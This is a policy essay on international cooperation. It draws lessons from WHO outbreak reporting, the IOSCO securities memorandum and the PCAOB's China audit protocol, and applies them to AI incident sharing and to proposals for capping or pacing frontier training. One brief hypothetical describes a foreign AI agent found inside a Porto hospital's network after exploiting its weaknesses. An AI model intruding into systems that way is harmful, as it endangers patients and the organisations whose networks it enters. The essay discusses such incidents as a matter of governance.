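In the reporting rule (s + p × d > c), c is the harm a state suffers from disclosure, including harm from travel and trade barriers. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) presents evidence from outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 that both poor surveillance and governments' unwillingness to report contribute to reporting delays.

States that report an outbreak have reason to fear travel and trade restrictions. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the WHO advised against such restrictions because they would not stop the virus. In *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, Worsnop (2016) counts 47 states that imposed them anyway, and argues that leaders wanted to protect themselves politically at home. Argentina and Cuba suspended flights from Mexico, and China and Russia banned some pork imports, although people don't catch influenza from eating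 pork. About a quarter of states also imposed barriers during the Ebola epidemic of 2014.

The Regulations allow a country to impose stricter measures than the WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds and explains them. If the grounds are poor, the WHO can only ask the country to reconsider. Worsnop (2017) points out in *Provoking Barriers* that governments therefore can't credibly promise not to impose such measures on a country that reports an outbreak. Ge found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, countries tended to impose stricter travel bans on those they disagreed with at the UN, which is a bad sign for candour between the United States and China.

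Companies and customers add to the damage. *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks* found that the travel industry's decisions contributed significantly to the halt in travel during the Ebola epidemic. During SARS, hotels in China lost 80% of their guests, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. The disease would have caused some of that loss even without an announcement. Only the extra loss caused by disclosure is a reason not to report, and nobody has measured it well.

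### South Africa and Omicron

South African scientists found a new variant of the COVID-19 virus within about two weeks of the earliest known sample. South Africa told the WHO about it on 24 November 2021 and announced it publicly the next day. That evening, Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries. On 26 November the WHO named the variant Omicron, and the European Union and the United States announced their own travel restrictions.

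South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. It had a strong case, because Dutch officials soon found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's announcement. The variant turned up in several other European countries within days, but the American ban still covered only southern Africa. Britain dropped its restrictions in mid-December and the United States did so at the end of the month. In January 2022 the WHO's emergency committee said that such restrictions had failed to limit Omicron's spread.

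The bans may have given some countries a few more days to prepare. But they applied to the countries that had looked hardest for the variant, and South Africa got no compensation.

South Africa reported anyway, probably in part because it had very little to gain from silence. Laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had found the same variant and were sharing its genetic sequence, so the world would have learned of it within days. South African scientists were also used to publishing their data. Travel bans would give a government much more reason to keep quiet if its own laboratory were the only one to have found a variant.

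### The first weeks of COVID-19

Several dates from the start of the pandemic are well established.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals notices about an unexplained pneumonia, and they leak |
| 31 December | The commission publishes a bulletin on 27 cases, which WHO staff find online |
| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks China for verification |
| 3 January | China replies with information on 44 cases |
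| 11–12 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence, and China shares sequences with the WHO |
| 13 January | Thailand reports the first confirmed case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese officials confirm publicly that the virus spreads between people |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency |

The WHO therefore learned of the outbreak from public sources, not from a Chinese notification, and China's substantive reply took about two days instead of one. The WHO's right to ask for verification was still useful, since China had taken more than two months to confirm SARS. But a prompt answer about the number of cases did not tell other countries how easily the virus spread, which they most needed to know.

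In 2021, an independent panel set up by the WHO's head at its members' request concluded that the WHO could have declared an emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days earlier than it did, and that China could have acted faster. It also criticised the many governments that, after the WHO's warning, waited through February to see what would happen. The panel thought the Regulations held back rapid action, partly because they make the WHO so careful about confidentiality and verification.

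Some claims about the start of the Covid-19 pandemic remain disputed. The Associated Press reported in 2020 that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before the sequence became public, while China maintains that it shared information promptly. Taiwan argues that it hinted at spread between people in its email to the WHO on 31 December 2019, but the WHO says the email did not mention this. Nobody has established when Chinese officials first knew that the virus was contagious, or whether it came from an animal market or a laboratory. The WHO's advisory group said in 2025 that China had still not supplied the data needed to determine where the virus came from.

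### New rules and an American exit

In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad set of amendments to the Regulations. A much-reduced version took effect in September 2025. The 2005 text said the WHO "may" share information about a serious risk when a government refuses its help, and the amended text says it "should". The amendments also add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the rules. The committee can't punish anyone, although the United States and the European Union had wanted something stricter.

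Eleven countries rejected the amendments, including the United States, Germany and Canada. Seven of them did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first, but the American objection was political. President Trump had given notice of withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Countries outside the WHO can still be parties to the Regulations, so leaving may not by itself end the American duty to report outbreaks, but it does weaken the WHO's budget and its access to American expertise.

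The WHO's members adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. Countries can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. They missed their May 2026 target. In November they recommitted to finishing in time for the WHO's annual assembly in May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

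### Samples in return for vaccines

Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In return, they would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from the shared material. The Agreement's target is for participating manufacturers to make 20% of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

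The idea grew out of Indonesia's decision, around the start of 2007, to stop sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories. Indonesia had learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a system for influenza in which manufacturers that use the samples sign contracts promising vaccines or other help. That agreement shows that such a bargain is possible for at least one disease.

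Extending the bargain to other diseases has been harder. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that in July 2026 richer countries wanted users to be able to download sequences anonymously. Developing countries would then struggle to show which company had used their data and owed them benefits. Their objection is sound, although open access helps researchers, especially in an emergency. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September countries were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part, and even which pathogens the annex would cover.

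The annex would not fully solve the problem South Africa faced. It rewards sharing samples, and the WHO would distribute the vaccines according to need, so a country that reported early would not necessarily get more than one that didn't. Vaccines that arrived months later would also not make up for flights cancelled the same evening.

### An equivalent reward for AI incidents

A country that suffers an AI incident could get technical help in return for reporting it. If a hospital in Porto found a foreign AI agent in its network, the agent's developer could send engineers, a list of the weaknesses the agent had used, and instructions for finding it elsewhere. Portugal would share the hospital's logs, which the developer may have no other way to get. Governments could also reward countries that report reliably by giving them early access to restricted models that are good at finding security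 flaws. Such access can be scarce, as when Anthropic at first released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations.

Software is easier to use as a reward than vaccines, because another copy costs almost nothing and a developer can give it to a particular government. But withholding urgent fixes from countries that don't report would be foolish, because an AI agent or a criminal could use their unpatched computers to attack everyone else. The reward should therefore be extras, such as training, early access and help with investigations.

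These rewards would do little for the United States, where the leading developers already have the engineers and the models. The American government would probably most value an assurance that foreign regulators won't ban a product just because its developer reported an incident promptly. The European Union could write a limited version of this assurance into its rules while keeping the power to act if the danger continued. That would bind regulators more firmly than the WHO's advice bound governments in 2021, but it wouldn't stop frightened customers from leaving.

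## Securities regulators and the inspection of Chinese auditors

Securities regulators, the agencies that oversee stock markets, ask each other for confidential bank and trading records thousands of times a year under a non-binding memorandum. Since 2022, American inspectors have also read the files of Chinese audit firms, which Beijing had withheld for more than a decade. In both cases a private company holds information that a foreign government wants, as is usually true after an AI incident.

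### Tracing a trade across borders

Suppose an executive in Milan learns of a secret takeover bid and buys the target's shares in New York through a broker in Singapore. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can see that somebody bought just before the announcement, but it can't make the broker name the customer. *Outsourcing and third-party relationships* (Silvers, 2021) describes the older remedies as slow and unreliable. A court could write to a foreign court, which might take years to answer. Treaties on criminal matters often helped only if both countries treated the conduct as a crime.

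After the attacks of 11 September 2001, when governments wanted to trace terrorists' money, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) drew up its *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002). The regulators that sign it declare an intention to help each other but take on no legal obligation. Each must still be able to obtain and hand over records detailed enough to reconstruct a trade, including who owned the account, who handled the order, the amount, time and price, and the path of the money through banks and brokers. Each must also be able to question witnesses.

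A regulator can refuse a request if helping would break its own law, if its country has already begun prosecuting the same people over the same facts, or on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest", but it has to give its reasons. It can't refuse on the ground that the conduct is legal in its own country.

The regulator that receives the records may use them for the purpose stated in its request and for related enforcement, including public proceedings. Any other use needs the sender's consent. If a court orders the recipient to disclose the records, the recipient must warn the sender before complying and raise whatever legal objections it can.

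These protections reduce what a regulator loses by disclosing information (c in the reporting rule), but that loss was already fairly small. The Singaporean regulator exposes a trader rather than its own government, and may need similar help from the SEC soon. A government that hands over an AI developer's records may be exposing a company it considers a national asset.

### Checking the law before admission

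The memorandum is not legally binding, but it works largely because its members have binding domestic laws that let them do what it requires. An applicant lists the statute behind each of its powers in a questionnaire and attaches the statutes. A team of foreign regulators then checks whether those laws allow what the memorandum requires. A country whose bank secrecy law blocks the exchange of information has to create an exception before it can join. According to Silvers, an accounting scholar at the University of Utah, the process typically takes about 13 months, including the passage of a new law. Nobody screens the signatories of the memoranda between AI institutes in this way.

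IOSCO also put pressure on regulators that didn't qualify. In 2005 it gave its members five years to sign or risk losing their votes. Flanagan (2013), in *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation*, reports that it later decided to bar members that still hadn't signed from nominating candidates for its leadership, and to suspend their votes and seats on policy committees. The International Monetary Fund also considers membership when it assesses a country's financial system. If a member stops cooperating after it joins, the others can set it a deadline, review its conduct, publicise its failure, or suspend or expel it.

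According to IOSCO, the memorandum had eight signatories in its first year and 129 by its twentieth anniversary. The figure in the organisation's 2026 work programme is 131. Without the memorandum, that many regulators would have to negotiate 8,515 separate agreements to cover every pair. China joined in 2007 and Russia in 2015, so membership doesn't depend on friendly relations with Washington.

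Requests rose from 3,330 in 2016 to 4,803 in 2017, and passed 5,500 in the year before the anniversary. The SEC made fewer than 600 of the 2017 requests, so American regulators are not the main users of this tool.

Members have been slower to accept heavier demands for information. In 2017 IOSCO approved an enhanced memorandum that also covers audit files and telephone and internet records, according to *IOSCO EMMOU* from the SFC, Hong Kong's securities regulator. Only 30 regulators had signed it by May 2025, according to Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU For Greater CrossBorder Assistance* (2025).

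The system also relies on requests, and members promise only "reasonable efforts" to volunteer information. A similar arrangement for AI would not have helped Australia until it knew about the breach of its health data portal.

### What changed when regulators joined

Regulators praise the memorandum. Mark Steward, then head of enforcement in Hong Kong, called it a "groundswell change" in what regulators could do, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*. Silvers tested such claims in two studies that relied on regulators having signed in different years.

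| Outcome | Compared with | Change once the memorandum linked the two regulators |
|---|---|---|
| SEC action against foreign companies listed in the US | Companies whose home regulator had not yet applied | From 0.63% to 1.92% of companies a year |
| Bid-ask spreads on shares listed abroad | Purely domestic shares | 18% to 35% narrower |
| Shareholdings of one country's investors in another | Unlinked pairs that include one of the same countries | 11% higher |

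The first result covers 1,652 companies from 1995 to 2010. In the raw figures, enforcement tripled, but the SEC was pursuing more foreign companies in general by the end of that period. After Silvers allowed for differences between countries and years, the odds of enforcement were still 2.2 times as high as before, a large increase from a small base.

The bid-ask spread is the gap between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share. Dealers widen it when they fear trading with someone with inside knowledge. A typical spread on a share listed abroad was about 2% of the price, so the estimated improvement would reduce it to between 1.3% and 1.6%.

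The investment study has the strongest design. Singapore joined in 2005 and was immediately linked to Germany, but its links to Denmark and Switzerland began only when those countries joined, in 2006 and 2010. A boom in Singapore would attract investors from all three countries, so it can't easily explain why German investment would rise in 2005 and Swiss investment five years later. Silvers also compared the real dates with invented ones, which did not produce the same result.

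The staggered dates make a causal reading plausible, but they don't prove it. Most rich countries joined early, so if a newcomer courted their investors while rewriting its laws, investment from members would have grown faster than from non-members even without the memorandum. The enforcement study is more exposed to this problem because the SEC is always one of the two regulators. Each foreign country has only one joining date, and anything else that changed there around that time could affect the result. Economists have also shown that staggered comparisons can mislead when an effect grows over time, because the early joiners become part of the benchmark for the late ones.

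Another study offers contrary evidence on investment. Chicago Booth's *When Financial Regulators Cooperate, Foreign Investors Benefit* describes work by Silvers and three colleagues on funds in third countries. According to Silvers's summary, the funds moved money into companies with an American listing and out of other companies from the same country, with no net change in investment between countries. He argues that the study could not measure the net change well because it could not control for economic conditions in the recipient country. More recently, Hayes and Silvers (2024) found in *Institutional mobility in global capital markets* that cooperation was associated with more cross-border mergers.

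Silvers wrote or co-wrote all these studies, so independent replication would be valuable. The effect on enforcement is probably real, because a regulator that can get bank records can bring cases it would otherwise drop. The size of the market effects is much less certain.

### The files China withheld

A company that sells shares in the United States must have its accounts audited, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors, including those in more than 50 jurisdictions. China refused to allow inspections, citing state secrets and sovereignty. Its membership of the IOSCO memorandum didn't help, because the original memorandum does not list audit files among the records that members must be able to supply, and it lets members refuse requests in the national interest. In 2013 the PCAOB signed its own memorandum with Chinese regulators on sharing documents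 for investigations, but it produced little.

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented sales worth about $300 million. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required the SEC to ban trading in companies that used uninspected auditors if China blocked inspections for three years in a row, starting with 2021. About 200 companies were at risk, with a combined value of $1 trillion to $2 trillion, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*.

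China began to give way before it signed anything. The PCAOB opened three investigations of Chinese and Hong Kong firms in March 2022, and China's securities regulator started helping it get documents in April. The two sides signed a protocol on 26 August. The August edition of the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists the main terms:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese officials.
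- Its inspectors see complete audit files and can keep what they need.
- They can interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

The PCAOB had more than 20 inspection protocols with other jurisdictions, and the one with China was the most detailed, according to the SEC's *Statement of Protocol*. The protocol with China prohibited redactions. For a few kinds of information, such as personal data, inspectors could look at the files but not take copies.

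### Thirty inspectors in Hong Kong

The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said on the day of signing that the real test would be access in practice. More than 30 of her staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG Huazhen, PwC's Hong Kong firm, and eight of their audits. They deliberately chose types of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. They also set two dates for the transfer of documents, and China met both, according to the December edition of the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022).

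On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB ruled that it had complete access to inspect audits of Chinese companies. Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022) explains that this reset the three-year countdown to delisting. Later that month Congress shortened the countdown to two years, so the threat became stronger after China had complied. According to CCH, the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, said that China had kept to the terms "at least in 2022".

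China did keep some companies out of future inspections. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Beijing may have found full access easier to accept because some of its most sensitive companies were already leaving the exchange.

The first inspection reports appeared in May 2023. In seven of the eight audits, inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. This doesn't mean the companies' accounts were false, and the PCAOB said it often finds similar problems when it first inspects firms in a country. In November 2023 it fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Most of the $7.9 million was for cheating on internal training tests.

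The PCAOB continued to impose penalties in 2025. In July it permanently barred a Hong Kong firm over its audit work for Luckin and two other companies, and fined the firm and its only partner $75,000, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, calls the 2022 deal hollow and complains that the failings inspectors document have no consequences. That complaint is exaggerated, given the fines and bans, though $75,000 is a small fine for auditing a listed company badly.

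Inspectors still have access to Chinese auditors. In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched his staff inspect audit firms in Shanghai and met senior regulators in Beijing. It was the first visit to mainland China by a PCAOB chair, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms* had argued after the Hong Kong test that mainland inspections would matter for the system to last, so the Shanghai inspections are a good sign. But Washington has been scrutinising the agreement more closely, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB reorganised its enforcement staff in November and created an international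 unit.

### Whether the threat did the work

A former securities regulator warned in the World Federation of Exchanges' *Political interference threatens advances in cross-border market regulation* that bringing politics into the dispute could damage cooperation between regulators. The fear was reasonable, but regulators had already spent more than a decade asking without threats, and China moved only after the law's countdown had begun. The threat probably worked partly because China's economy was weak in 2022 and its companies' share prices had fallen steeply, which made losing American investors more costly.

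Frontier AI developers in the two countries face no comparable threat. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models in China, so Beijing can't threaten to bar them from its market. Washington already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. It could offer to relax those restrictions in return for inspections, but many American officials want to keep them whatever China agrees to. The EU has more leverage over American developers, because it can order their models off its market.

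The audit deal was also one-sided in practice. Almost no American companies list in mainland China, so the United States had very little to open to inspection in return. China would be unlikely to let Americans inspect its AI laboratories without asking for the same access to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The deal's narrow scope helped too. An inspector reads a finished file about one company's accounts for one year. Training a frontier model takes months and uses methods that keep changing, and nobody has agreed on which documents would show that a run was safe. Records of a single incident are closer to an audit file. An IOSCO-style questionnaire on AI incidents could cover the powers in this table, though most governments could not yet show that they have them all.

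| Power over securities records | Equivalent for an AI incident | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct a trade | Reconstruct what an agent did from its logs | No US federal rule makes developers report incidents |
| Name the account's owner | Name whoever ran the agent | The trail may end at a rented server |
| Question a witness | Question the developer's engineers | Britain's AI institute has no such power |
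| Send the records abroad | Send the logs abroad | The EU needs a confidentiality arrangement with the other country |

The PCAOB also judged China's compliance itself, without an arbitrator, and could withdraw its approval at any time. It could judge with some confidence because listed companies publish their accounts and name their auditors, so its staff had a complete list of audits to choose from. Neither Washington nor Beijing has a list of the other's training runs, so an inspector could get everything they asked for at one data centre and never learn of another. If both governments judged compliance, each could also accuse the other of cheating, with nobody to settle the dispute.

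### Audit files and model weights

Audit files are far less sensitive than a model's weights or training methods. A copy of a Chinese bank's audit file would show a rival the bank's bad loans but would not let it take over the bank's business, whereas a rival with enough chips could run a frontier model the same day it obtained a copy of the weights. Training methods are even harder to protect during an inspection. Letting inspectors look without taking copies, as the protocol did for personal data, would not help, because an inspector who had understood a method would still know it after leaving.

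China fought for a decade to keep audit files secret, then handed them over when the economic cost of withholding them became high enough. Governments may therefore be more flexible about AI secrets than they now claim. But no plausible trade concession would compensate the United States for giving China the weights of its best model, so the audit protocol cannot be copied for weights and training methods.

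This objection is much weaker when applied to sharing the logs of an incident that crossed a border. A developer could limit those logs to what the agent did on the victim's computers, and the victim may already have part of that record.

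## Proposals for joint oversight of frontier training

Proposals to give other governments a say in the training of AI models range from exchanging notices about large training runs to building the most powerful models in one shared project. The table orders them by how much freedom a state would give up.

| Proposal | Who would decide | What would trigger action | What would happen on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
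| Shared notice of large runs | Each government, about its own companies | A planned run above an agreed size | The other side stops sending notices |
| Common tests before training continues | National agencies using the same tests | A model that reaches a set level of ability | The developer's own government blocks it |
| Coordinated pacing | National legislatures and agencies | A new model that advances the frontier | Legal penalties at home, export controls abroad |
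| International cap | A council of the leading powers | A run above the cap | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Joint development | The member states | A plan to train a new model | Exclusion from the project |

### Notice and common tests

The EU already requires notice of large training runs, but the notices go to the European Commission, not to the US or Chinese governments. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) sketch how the United States and China might start exchanging such information. The two countries' leaders would issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. Governments would also tell each other where their large data centres are.

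Common tests require more, because a bad result has to have consequences. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column. The company's own government would most likely judge that proof. Washington and Beijing may exchange testing methods, but neither has promised to stop a company whose model fails.

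### Pacing

Pacing means slowing the development of new models, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they reasoned no company or country can slow down alone. The letter doesn't call for a slowdown now, so people could sign it whether or not they thought one was needed.

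Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has gone further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November he outlined American legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its main elements:

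- Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would get much the same access as employees.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.
- A powerful new model could not help develop its successor for 60 to 90 days.

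An agency could extend the waiting period, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Anthropic already observes a 14-day version that exempts safety work.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how quickly AI is building AI. If each generation takes 120 days to build with the previous one's help, a 90-day wait stretches the cycle to 210 days and cuts the pace by 43%. If automation shortens the work to 30 days, the same wait stretches the cycle to 120 days and cuts the pace by 75%. The rule therefore bites hardest when development is fastest. (In practice the cuts would be smaller, because developers could keep working with older models during the wait.)

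In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. The answer matters for a treaty, because one that China kept would remove only the first of Amodei's reasons. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks.

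### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which big companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He thinks large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but the many businesses that make small custom models can't. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that METR, an evaluator Amodei favours, is partly funded by a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

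The complaint about small models is weak if the rules apply only to frontier developers, as Amodei intends. The leaders would still gain some protection, because a challenger would face the costs of the rules just as it caught up. The complaint about evaluators is a good reason to let a public body choose and pay them. Pacing also has critics who want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for slowing it down.

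Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down without waiting for permission, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Anthropic has done so to some extent, delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. But American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that delayed much longer could lose its lead. The two companies could avoid this by slowing down together, but Amodei thinks some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal.

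### What Washington and Beijing have said

Trump, who has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", said when he signed the White House accord in September that super intelligence would have a winner and a loser, and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. However, the accord's promises could later be turned into law.

Congress could pass an American pacing law over the president's veto, but only with many Republican votes. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects the Democrats to have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at those minimums, 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. Congress still could not make a treaty with China this way,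 because only the president can negotiate one.

Chinese reactions have been hostile to Amodei's plan, though not to cooperation in general. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, describing the September version as an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". The newspaper has a point. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei combines pacing with tight controls on chip exports and wants to keep China from overtaking the United States. A government is unlikely to accept a slowdown designed to keep it in second place. Xi called in Shenzhen for closer coordination on AI's safety risks, but that doesn't commit China to anything on training.

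### A draft treaty with a cap

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Their draft, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit others. Its decisions would need consensus. A technical body would run the system day to day under a director-general whom the council appoints for four years. It would apply these limits:

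| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, access to all code and data, approved techniques only, and written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

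The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold. The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips that took about three days to cross the EU's threshold would reach the cap in seven hours. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times as much computation as the cap allows.

The draft sets a lower limit on further training because 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the main cap by mid-2025. Anyone can download some of these models, so a treaty can't withdraw them, but it can bar developers from improving them with another large run. The limit applies to each run, so a developer could avoid it by splitting one large run into ten small ones unless negotiators decide to count runs on the same model together.

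The members would deny chips to countries that stayed out. If a state or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A member could use force without the council's prior approval, and the council would review the action afterwards.

The consensus requirement means that the United States or China could block a surprise inspection on its own territory, or a finding that it had cheated. Scher and colleagues don't solve this problem. They expect both countries to keep spying on each other, and a refusal would look suspicious. But enforcement between the two would rest mainly on each country's fear of what the other might do.

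### Checking the arithmetic

Under the draft, nobody could keep a cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts:

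16 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second

1.58 × 10^16 × 604,800 seconds ≈ 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP

The estimate is right for chips running at full speed, but real training wastes much of a chip's capacity. At 40% of full speed, the same run would take about 18 days.

At full speed, a cluster at the 16-chip limit would need two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP cap on training new models, which is slow enough to deter most cheats. But it would reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of existing models in 73 days, so restricting cluster size does much less to prevent violations of that limit.

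### Why a fixed cap leaks

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching what 10^24 FLOP achieved at the start would take 10^24 ÷ 3^n FLOP after n years.

| Years after the cap begins | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
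|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

Shortly after the fourth year, the run would no longer need approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. And the historical average may now be too low, since Amodei reported in September that AI's growing role in building its successors had made progress drastically faster. If the computation needed fell by a factor of ten a year, the run would no longer need approval after two years.

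The draft lets the director-general lower the thresholds immediately when waiting would endanger security. The change lasts 30 days unless the council approves it, so either the United States or China could let it lapse. Repeatedly lowering the thresholds would eventually bring ordinary computers under the rules, so Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into better algorithms, though they concede that banning research is normally a bad idea. The ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to win support for, because it would cover ideas that a few people can develop with very little equipment.

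### How an agreement would end

A government will be more willing to accept a cap if it knows how the cap might end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed the exit clauses of earlier arms and environmental treaties. Most set a time limit or let members leave, and none defined a success condition that would end the treaty.

| Treaty | Length | Notice to leave | What happened |
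|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| START (1991) | 15 years | 6 months | It ran its full term |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has expired |

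Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took that long to build, so members could respond if an outsider started catching up.

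Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. Their proposed agreement has no end date, and a state would have to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During those months it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other members could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

Finke's cap ends unless members agree to keep it, so a disagreement favours the government least worried about AI. Scher and colleagues' cap stays until both powers agree to lift it, which gives the advantage to the more worried one. A sceptical government would be much more likely to sign Finke's version, but five years may not be long enough to solve the technical problem.

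A time limit is easy to check but has little to do with whether AI has become safe. Finke rates progress in safety research as a more accurate condition for lifting the cap, though experts might not agree on when there had been enough. Another possible condition is the absence of AI incidents, but Finke warns that somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. This condition would also give governments that wanted the cap lifted a reason to hide their incidents, which would damage incident sharing.

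### Building models together

Joint development would replace at least some competing projects with one that several governments control. Members could then balance safety work against speed without worrying that another member would overtake them. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting their cap.

A blueprint for multinational development by Yoshua Bengio and others proposes a less demanding version, in which countries other than the United States and China pool money, computing power and researchers to build advanced AI. This wouldn't require agreement from Trump or Xi. But unless the two leading powers joined or accepted limits of their own, the project would add another competitor to the race rather than end it. It might still give its members a place in later negotiations, because they would have AI development of their own that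 they could agree to limit.

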